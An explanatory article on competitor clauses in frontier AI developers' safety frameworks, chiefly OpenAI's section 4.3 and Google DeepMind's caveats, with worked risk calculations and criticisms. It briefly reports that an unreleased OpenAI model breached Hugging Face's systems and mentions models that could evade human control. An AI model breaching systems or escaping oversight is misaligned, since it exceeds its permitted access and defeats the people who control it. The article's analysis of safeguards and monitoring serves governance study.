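# Competitor clauses that let AI developers relax safeguards when rivals advance

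## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and competitor clauses

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

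Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, any provision that makes a developer's safeguards or pauses depend on what other developers do. The simplest kind allows a company to lower the protections on a dangerous model after a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Without such a clause, a company's response under a framework normally depends on what it finds in its own model.

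### Who has a framework, and who can change it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and four more joined them later. When the summit met, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

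METR's latest count of companies with such policies, in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is twelve, unchanged from the March 2025 edition. The nine additions are Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. When METR compiled its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the eight remaining signatories had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

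These frameworks began as voluntary policies, and the companies that wrote them can rewrite them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "voluntary" and "a living document". METR's index of these documents, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to the dates on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its latest public version still appears to be Version 2, from April 2025.

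Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks, as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But the companies still set their own thresholds and responses. A company that finds its commitments too strict can publish a new version of its policy. If the current version has a competitor clause, the company can also relax its safeguards without revising the policy.

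### From a test to a decision

Under a safety framework, a developer ordinarily tests a model, judges whether it has crossed a capability threshold, applies safeguards, and then deploys the model or holds it back. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in the framework, at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI, for example, has published in some detail its procedure for a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon from an agent already known to science.

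Its testers cover five stages of making such a weapon: the idea, acquiring materials, scaling up, formulation and release. Specialists wrote the tests, which include practical matters such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, and they equip it with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). They run automated tests first, with performance levels fixed in advance that indicate a possible crossing of the threshold. They can then check the results with slower studies, such as trials in a wet laboratory or probing by human experts.

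The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company. For the novice case, the group decides whether the model has reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines this as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a person with a basic relevant technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI uses the same definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, which gives the example of advice that is comparable to a conversation with a subject expert, hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and accurate enough to get a failed procedure working. The group considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than relying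 on a single score, and may ask for further study before it decides.

If the answer is yes, the developer has to apply safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). OpenAI requires security controls for a High model while it is still in development, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. In the novice's case, the model might refuse the request and withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Monitors might catch a user who still gets through. OpenAI might also limit some abilities to people it has reason to trust. Its staff compile a report that lists each way the harm could happen, the safeguard against it, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains.

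The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, makes the final decision and may accept some remaining risk. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. At that threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

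Other developers describe and address the same danger differently. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and exemptions for trusted users. Microsoft, as METR quotes its framework, commits to applying safeguards until the risk from the model is no higher than "medium". xAI requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. An outsider could check xAI's criterion more easily than OpenAI's if xAI released the benchmark, but a refusal rate doesn't directly measure whether a novice could succeed, which is the main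 concern.

Most of these commitments leave much to the company's judgment even before any competitor clause applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found many commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

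### Early detection and the response to it

Early detection means finding a dangerous capability in testing, before it has caused severe harm. The chain depends on early detection because safeguards take time to build and some releases cannot be undone. A company can switch off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded the weights. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards.

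Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds in time to respond before a model reaches one of its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a critical level. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" to give notice that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. If models improve so quickly that the buffer looks too thin, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how imminent the risk is and draws up a response plan. OpenAI similarly starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has.

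OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A buffer also leaves some room for capabilities that testers underestimated.

A warning from a test lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it. Suppose testers find in March that a model due for release in June could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The test makes people safer if the company spends the three months on refusals, monitoring and restricted access, or postpones the release. If the company releases the model unchanged in June, the model is as dangerous as it would have been without the test. Publishing the result might help governments and hospitals prepare, but that protects people much less than keeping the ability out of an attacker's hands.

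The commitment to hold back matters as much as the quality of the tests, and not every developer makes it. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which, like others in its series, promised a pause whenever adequate safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that ties some commitments to what rivals do.

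### Baseline risk, marginal risk and the four kinds of clause

The usual argument for a competitor clause depends on the distinction between baseline risk, which exists whether or not the developer acts, and marginal risk, which the developer's model adds to that baseline.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a biological attack by novices is 1 in 1,000 while no capable model is available, and that releasing developer A's model without safeguards would raise it to 5 in 1,000. The baseline is then 1 in 1,000 and A's marginal risk is 4 in 1,000. If rival B first releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the baseline that A faces rises to 5 in 1,000. A's own release may then add very little risk, since an attacker whom A turns away can go to B, though it may add some if A's model is cheaper, easier to reach, or better at one step of the work. A's marginal risk has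 shrunk, but the total risk is no lower than before.

The safeguards a developer must maintain therefore depend heavily on whether it promised to limit absolute or marginal risk. If A promised to keep the absolute risk from its model low, it must maintain the same safeguards after B's release, whereas a promise to keep only its marginal risk low lets A relax them if B has been careless.

Not every competitor clause relies on this reasoning in the same way, or permits the same thing. The known ones fall into four kinds:

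- Permission to lower safeguards: OpenAI may, under stated conditions, reduce what it requires of itself in a given area of capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.
- Adoption that depends on others: Google DeepMind attaches to its framework the caveat that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.
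- Commitments that bind only in stated competitive situations: Anthropic has adopted a set of commitments for scenarios in which it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.
- Thresholds measured against models already available: Meta, in wording that METR quotes, sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, which leaves room to discount abilities that other models already offer.

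## OpenAI's clause on rivals that release without comparable safeguards

OpenAI adopted its competitor clause on 15 April 2025, as section 4.3 ("Marginal risk") of Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023 (OpenAI 2023), set limits that did not depend on what other companies did. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk before and after protective measures. It could deploy a model only if the rating after those measures was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was "high" or below.

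OpenAI presents the clause in Version 2's change log as a clarification of its "focus on marginal risk". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which compares the two versions, Zach Stein-Perlman calls it a new section. Anthropic had already put a similar provision in a footnote to its own policy in 2024.

### The trigger and the proof it requires

The clause applies when a rival develops or releases a system of High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The capability must fall in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that such a rival could raise the baseline risk and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

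The word "develops" makes the trigger wider than most accounts suggest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published with the new version, mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. A rival's unreleased model also adds to the baseline risk, through theft, misuse by staff or the model's own actions. But outsiders will usually know little about what it can do or how the rival protects it.

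OpenAI may respond only if it can "rigorously confirm" that the trigger has occurred. It sets no standard of proof, lists no acceptable evidence and assigns no outside body to check. Its more recent statements suggest that confirmation would often be difficult. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position. The company cited this as an example of having to make safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Without that knowledge, OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that a rival falls short unless the rival has released a model that OpenAI can test.

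Once it has confirmation, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the level of safeguards it requires "in that capability area". A rival's release without comparable biology safeguards would therefore not justify loosening OpenAI's protections against cyberattacks under the clause. "Accordingly" implies that OpenAI's response should be proportionate to the rival's failing, but the text contains no formula for this.

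### Three conditions, and who judges them

OpenAI must first assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI doesn't quantify a meaningful increase or state the baseline for measuring it, though the natural reading is the level of risk after the rival has acted. On that reading, OpenAI can meet the condition while risk stays at the higher level the rival created, as long as the adjustment doesn't add much to it.

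OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. The text doesn't require it to name the rival, list the safeguards it has lowered, or give notice before the change takes effect.

The last condition sets the minimum level of safeguards that the clause allows. OpenAI must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and must share information to validate this claim. The minimum depends on the rival, so if the rival's protections are poor, OpenAI's need only be slightly better. The clause also gives no way to decide which company is more protective if, for example, one has better refusals and the other has better monitoring. OpenAI does not specify who would receive the validating information. Under its general disclosure rules, it may redact or summarize what it publishes about safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety.

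Section 4.3 doesn't say who decides, so OpenAI's usual procedure presumably applies. Under that procedure, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. The board may reverse the decision. OpenAI therefore judges the rival's safeguards, the effect on overall risk and whether its own remaining protections are adequate, although it stands to gain commercially from concluding that it can relax its safeguards.

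### Baseline risk as an ordinary input

Under Section 4.2, OpenAI also considers rivals when it routinely decides whether the safeguards on a particular deployment "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group takes into account the model's capability level, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group estimates the baseline by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the capability thresholds.

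The two sections differ in what they require of OpenAI:

| | Section 4.2 | Section 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conduct by others | Deployment of a model above a capability threshold | Development or release of such a model without comparable safeguards |
| Evidence | A review of the deployments and "any public evidence" of their safeguards | Rigorous confirmation |
| Effect | Helps decide whether the safeguards on one deployment are sufficient | Changes the level of safeguards required in a capability area |
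| The three conditions | Not repeated | Required |

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group reviews a new model while several rival models with weak safeguards are on the market. The group could reason that attackers already have what they need, so the new model adds little risk and modest safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk. OpenAI would then have taken its rivals' conduct into account without acknowledging an adjustment or showing that it remained more protective than they were.

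The two sections can also be read together more strictly. Section 4.3 specifically covers lowering requirements because of a rival, and allows this "only if" OpenAI meets the conditions. On this reading, the baseline in section 4.2 is background information, and any reduction based on it must meet the conditions in section 4.3. The baseline could even support more caution, since a model adds more risk when every comparable model is well protected. This seems the better reading of the document as a whole, but neither section refers to the other, so OpenAI could defend the looser one.

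OpenAI's disclosure rules provide a partial check. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context about the model. If competitors' weak safeguards were decisive, OpenAI would have to mention them to give a faithful account, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had left them out.

### A biological threshold that doesn't move with rivals

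OpenAI measures its High threshold for biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021. If ten competitors release models that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, OpenAI's next model with the same ability still counts as High. The 2023 framework set no baseline year. Its lowest rating for biological and chemical weapons covered help comparable to "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines.

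Because the date is fixed, competitors' releases can affect how much protection OpenAI decides a dangerous model needs, but not whether the model counts as dangerous. This makes relaxation easier to notice. If the threshold rose with competitors' models, OpenAI could lower its safeguards by finding that its own model was no longer High. With a fixed threshold, it has to classify the model as High and then defend the safeguards it chooses.

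The cybersecurity threshold has a less definite baseline. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, but OpenAI attaches no date to "existing". If a competitor's model had already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI might argue that its own model removed nothing. Its criteria for selecting the areas it tracks weigh against that argument, because they are based on what people could do "without access to frontier AI". The High threshold for self-improvement does have a dated baseline, which is the position of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

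### A worked case: a rival's biology model with weak refusals

Suppose company B sells online access to a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and users can get past its refusals by simply rewording their requests. OpenAI has a similarly capable model with much stronger safeguards and is considering whether to relax them.

OpenAI must first confirm that B's model reaches the High threshold. The model's weak refusals make this easier, because OpenAI's testers can get dangerous answers through an ordinary account. They then have to decide how much help the model must give novices to meet the threshold. Stein-Perlman points out that the threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

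OpenAI must also confirm that B lacks comparable safeguards. Apart from refusals, B's safeguards might include monitoring conversations, investigating suspicious customers and closing their accounts. Even if testers got a few dangerous answers, OpenAI wouldn't know whether B would catch a real attacker during weeks of laboratory work. OpenAI might need B's cooperation to find out.

OpenAI then has to estimate how lowering its safeguards would affect overall risk. In a hypothetical case, 70% of would-be attackers can get the help they need from rival B's model, 2% can get it from OpenAI's, and anyone who fails with one model tries the other. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 70.6% of attackers succeed with at least one model: the 70% who succeed with B's, plus 2% of the remaining 30%. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until 69% of attackers succeed with its model, the share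 who succeed with at least one rises to 90.7%. OpenAI's safeguards would still be slightly more protective than B's, so it would meet that requirement, but it would fail the condition on overall risk.

The result changes if everyone who can get past OpenAI's safeguards can also get past B's. The share of successful attackers is then 70% before and after the relaxation, and OpenAI could claim that it had added no risk. The truth would probably lie between these extremes. The case for relaxing therefore depends heavily on how far the two companies' safeguards stop the same people, which is hard to estimate, and the framework gives no method for doing so.

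If OpenAI concludes that it meets the conditions, it may lower its safeguards in biology and chemistry. The text doesn't list which ones. Judging by the examples in the framework's appendix, OpenAI might drop some identity checks, open the model to a wider group of users, or rely on fewer human reviewers. It could also let the model fail more often to refuse requests it should refuse.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could relax the security controls that protect the model's weights, because it counts security controls among its safeguards in one passage and lists the two separately in others. The condition on overall risk is a strong reason to keep the controls, since B's customers can only send requests to B's model, whereas someone who stole OpenAI's weights could remove all of the model's refusals and run it unobserved.

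OpenAI would have to keep its biological safeguards stronger than B's, and its requirements in cybersecurity and self-improvement would stay the same. It would still have to test the model and treat it as High. It would also have to announce the adjustment and provide evidence that it remained more protective than B.

If rival B fixed its refusals a month later, OpenAI would have to strengthen its own safeguards enough to keep them stronger than B's. But the clause has no expiry date and doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to return to its original level of safeguards once B's become comparable.

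The restraints are weaker still if B publishes its weights, because users can then remove B's safeguards, which puts the floor close to zero. OpenAI could also argue more easily that relaxing its own safeguards adds no risk, at least if its model is no better than B's at any step of the work. Public acknowledgement might then be the most demanding condition left.

### Criticisms of the clause

Reactions came within a day of the announcement. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that some experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all. Much of the criticism concerned changes other than the competitor clause, such as OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from the risks it tracks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for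 a particular purpose).

Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Their description goes somewhat further than the framework's text, which lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards under certain conditions but not abandon them. However, the clause covers Critical systems, and a lower standard for adequate safeguards could presumably shorten the halt in development that OpenAI promises at that level.

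Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told the magazine that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw the clause as a sign of a race to the bottom. He took it to show that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions.

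OpenAI anticipated this objection. It says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." That condition prevents OpenAI from undercutting the company that triggered the clause, but OpenAI could still give up most of its safety advantage over that company, and other developers may respond to its lower safeguards. Marcus is right that the requirements can change with the market. The text doesn't prove his claim that competitive pressure decides everything, and the costly suspension of training in 2026 counts against it.

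Zvi Mowshowitz is more sympathetic in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argues that the clause creates good incentives if companies agree on what counts as dangerous. A company gains less from a reckless release because its competitors can follow, and OpenAI's public acknowledgement draws attention to the recklessness. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry".

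He would nonetheless tighten the clause by requiring OpenAI to name the other company and explain exactly what that company is doing wrong. He would also require that OpenAI's model be no more capable than the rival's and that its protections include everything the rival does and more, in the judgment of a trusted third party. Otherwise, two companies could each accuse the other of acting recklessly. The clause meets these demands only in part. OpenAI could hardly validate a comparison without identifying the rival to whoever checks it, but the checker need not be independent, and OpenAI need not make the evidence public.

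OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. These assessors could verify OpenAI's side of a comparison with a rival's safeguards, but someone would still need similar access to the rival to verify the other side.

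Mowshowitz also worries that the clause would be an easy excuse to relax safeguards, especially when the competitor is well behind. A rival's model must reach High to trigger the clause, but it could barely reach High while OpenAI's is far more capable and would help an attacker a great deal. Only the condition on overall risk guards against this. He adds that keeping its precautions would probably be in OpenAI's own interest, whatever other companies do.

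Stein-Perlman calls the section "good" but doesn't trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival. He thinks a promise to announce the change and share evidence is better than no promise. Such a promise might also make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The text gives him no reason for greater trust, since OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept the promise.

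His other, more damaging objection is that the standard for High safeguards, which requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is so vague that it would fit any level of danger. A company with such a flexible standard may never need to invoke the clause, because it can judge weaker safeguards sufficient. Section 4.2 makes this easier by including the baseline risk among the considerations. OpenAI's appendix lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI describes these as illustrations and doesn't commit to any particular result.

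The most systematic critique is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025). They sort the framework's provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses an action by a particular decision-maker. They conclude that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous capabilities, "especially if other developers do so". They also object that OpenAI studies competition only with a view to tolerating more danger, and they regard this as support for the hypothesis that unregulated developers will race to the bottom.

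The clause's wording largely supports the first conclusion. "Could adjust" gives permission, and section 4.3 has no provision for raising safeguards when competitors behave well. In an endnote, Coggins and colleagues go further and write that the framework "encourages" greater tolerance. That claim is harder to defend, because OpenAI may act "only if" it meets the conditions, which Coggins and colleagues quote in full.

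Their test is also very strict, because it treats a provision as guaranteed only if nobody can work around it. By that standard the framework, which they describe as materially just a PDF file, requires nothing, and a version with no competitor clause would fail in the same way. The one absolute rule they identify is that the Safety Advisory Group can't block a decision by the company's leadership, so the group couldn't stop the leadership from relying on section 4.3, however weak the evidence about the rival.

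They argue that the board committee provides little independent oversight because the chief executive co-leads it. Their evidence is the 2024 announcement of its founding members, which doesn't show who was on it when OpenAI adopted the clause.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, it said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also reported that one new safeguard, monitoring the company's most capable models, takes about 20% more computing power. A competitor without such monitoring could use that capacity for training or customers, which gives some idea of the commercial pressure to invoke a competitor clause.

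OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the start of December 2026. In the April 2025 version, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it linked to the April 2025 announcement as the governing framework. OpenAI still used the same levels in November, when it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

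In the meantime, OpenAI has started using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. OpenAI described these changes in November without announcing a new version of the framework, so Section 4.3 appears to remain in force. OpenAI has not said whether it will keep the section in the rewrite.

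OpenAI has recently proposed a different answer to the same competitive problem. As InfoCom reported in December, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies build more capable models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. If every major developer complied, OpenAI would have less reason to lower its own safeguards, but it has not specified how anyone would enforce the limits.

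## Google DeepMind's caveat on industry-wide adoption, and baselines at other developers

Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included the caveat that some safeguards protect society much less if only one developer adopts them. The caveat predates OpenAI's proposal for shared limits by almost two years. At first, the company also said it might not adopt its own protocols if others didn't adopt similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025, but in the same edition it began to consider rivals' models when deciding whether its own were safe enough to release.

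### The caveat across four versions

Version 1.0, from May 2024, has no such caveat. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the warning level in its tests before suitable safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take additional steps, such as more precise testing. Industry practice could still influence how much protection two of the safeguard levels gave. The lowest security level consisted of industry-standard controls, and one level of deployment safeguards called for the "full suite of prevailing industry safeguards" where appropriate. At the next deployment level, the company had to set its own robustness target and show that its safeguards met it.

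Version 2.0, from February 2025, introduced the caveat on its first page. Google DeepMind described some of its measures as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and wrote that adopting them would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. It added that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

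This very broad competitor clause covers every protocol in the document, including the tests, whereas OpenAI's covers only the safeguards in a given capability area. Google DeepMind didn't specify how many organizations had to fall short, or by how much. It set no minimum for its own safeguards and didn't promise to tell anyone if it relied on the clause. But by writing "may depend," the company only warned readers that it might not keep the other commitments, without announcing any particular response.

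Version 2.0 also weakened the language on pausing. A response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold, where version 1.0 used "would".

In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped the "may depend" sentence and the description of its measures as recommendations for the industry. It still said that some measures lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly, and that its own adoption is effective "only if" all relevant organizations provide similar protection. Version 3.1, from April 2026, repeats this passage almost word for word.

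There is no sign of a version later than 3.1. In late September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) still described 3.1 as the newest edition. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, used the "tracked capability levels" that version 3.1 introduced. These are lower thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe.

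With that sentence deleted, Google DeepMind no longer claims a general right to leave its protocols unadopted because other developers have not adopted theirs. It couldn't cite the sentence to defend skipping a test. But it hasn't promised to follow the protocols whatever its rivals do. In version 3.1, the company still writes that it may change its approach over time, and its security levels are still recommendations.

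Version 3.0 also dropped the explicit language about pausing deployment or development. The main restraint is now an approval process. A model that has reached a critical level may go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has approved the case for its safety. This is stricter in one respect than version 2.0, which required such approval only before general release.

### How rivals' models count in the release decision

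Under version 3.0, when Google DeepMind judges whether its deployment safeguards against misuse are sufficient, it considers how well they work, how widely it will release the model, how often related incidents have occurred, and the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The corresponding passage in version 2.0 gave only the likelihood and consequences of misuse as examples of what to consider.

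A fuller description of the comparison, retained in version 3.1, gives the example of another company that has publicly deployed a model at the same capability level with less effective safeguards than Google's. In that case, Google's deployment is "less likely to materially increase risk". OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival. In Google's framework, this is only part of the example, and the shorter summary elsewhere omits it. Google also doesn't have to rigorously confirm the rival's failings, publicly acknowledge that it relied on them, or share evidence for the comparison.

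The final test in version 3.1 is whether "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" is acceptable. This measures marginal risk, so Google could pass it with weak safeguards if a rival's similar model were already easy to misuse.

Google DeepMind may judge security for model weights below the recommended level to be adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Google only has to match others, whereas OpenAI has to stay more protective than its rival. Google would also struggle to make the comparison accurately, since companies have good reason to keep their security details secret.

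The company may also adjust the recommended level itself, for instance when its model isn't meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. Version 2.0 had a similar provision, but its example concerned widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks." That wording at least required Google to consider whether the other models had done any harm. A rival's weaker security is no evidence that a model is safe, while a clean record is some evidence, though weak, especially soon after release.

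Google doesn't use the comparison everywhere. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human control, its list of considerations for deployment safeguards doesn't include other companies' models. This makes sense, because a model that escapes its developer's control is no less dangerous if a rival's model could do the same. The comparison of security levels still applies to these models.

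Version 3.1 slightly tightened the criteria by removing the words "for example". Under version 3.0, Google would accept a model's risk if, "for example", the listed conditions were met, so it could have accepted the risk on other grounds. The conditions are still flexible because they rest on "considerations such as" those listed.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rival's weak safeguards had influenced a decision. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the update overall, particularly the earlier thresholds and higher security standard. But the reviewer criticizes the new governance section for not identifying who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also doesn't specify when Google would consult external experts or what information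 they would receive.

Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That probably wouldn't cover a decision to relax safeguards because of a rival, since Google would relax them only after concluding that the added risk was acceptable.

These criteria may soon matter. In the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Google said it couldn't rule out that without mitigations the model was approaching Google's critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information. The company said it had added mitigations in response.

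### The argument from stolen weights

Google DeepMind's main example of why collective action matters is the security of model weights. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of version 2.0, calls this "a collective-action problem". A thief who wants a dangerous capability usually doesn't care which company trained the model, so he can steal from the one with the weakest security. If one company improves its security, the thief may simply go to a competitor.

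Suppose, for example, that a group of thieves tries to steal from every company that has a model with a certain dangerous capability. Ordinary security fails half the time, but one company can improve its security so that it fails only 5% of the time. The outcome of each attempt is independent of the others.

| Companies with the capability | Chance of at least one theft, all with ordinary security | Chance if one company improves its security |
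|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 94.1% |

The same investment lowers the chance of theft by 45 percentage points when the company is alone, but by less than 3 points when it has four rivals with poor security. If all five companies improve their security, the chance of a theft from any of them falls to 22.6%. If one company publishes its weights, people can get them without stealing, and the other companies' security gives almost no protection against misuse of that capability.

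The numbers support Google DeepMind's claim that one company's security loses much of its social value when others don't follow. But its claim that its measures are effective "only if" all relevant organizations provide similar protection, read literally, goes further than these results, because a careful company with one careless rival still removes almost a third of the risk.

In its framework, Google DeepMind also repeatedly weighs higher security levels against their potential harm to innovation. It bases these levels on a scale from RAND, a research organization, where higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers. For a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers, Google DeepMind recommends level 4, but emphasizes that the whole frontier AI field must adopt it. If only one company did so, it would bear the full burden and society would get only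 part of the benefit.

In its announcement, Google DeepMind concludes from this argument that all frontier developers should work together on stronger security and common standards. In version 2.0, it also concluded that its own adoption might depend on other developers' adoption. This second conclusion makes the problem harder to solve, because each company that waits gives the others a reason to wait.

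### When the argument from stolen weights is weaker

The argument assumes that a thief can get an equally capable model elsewhere, which he can't if one company's model is well ahead of the rest. If a company has a nine-month lead, then for those nine months it is in the position of the single company in the example, where better security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 5%. During that time, its rivals' poor security gives society no reason to accept weaker security from it. Once they catch up, its security matters less, but governments and defenders will have had nine months to prepare.

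The provisions that would let Google DeepMind accept weaker security refer to models with similar capabilities, or to a model whose capabilities aren't "meaningfully different" from those of public models. But the general caveat at the start of its framework has no such limit.

The gap matters most for AI research. Google writes that a model that can automate this research could help someone with enough computing power reach much more powerful capabilities quickly. The first company to build such a model would, at least briefly, be the only one a thief could steal it from. Yet Google emphasizes action by the whole field most strongly here. The first company's security would still be extremely valuable, even if Google is right that no company can maintain such strong security alone for long.

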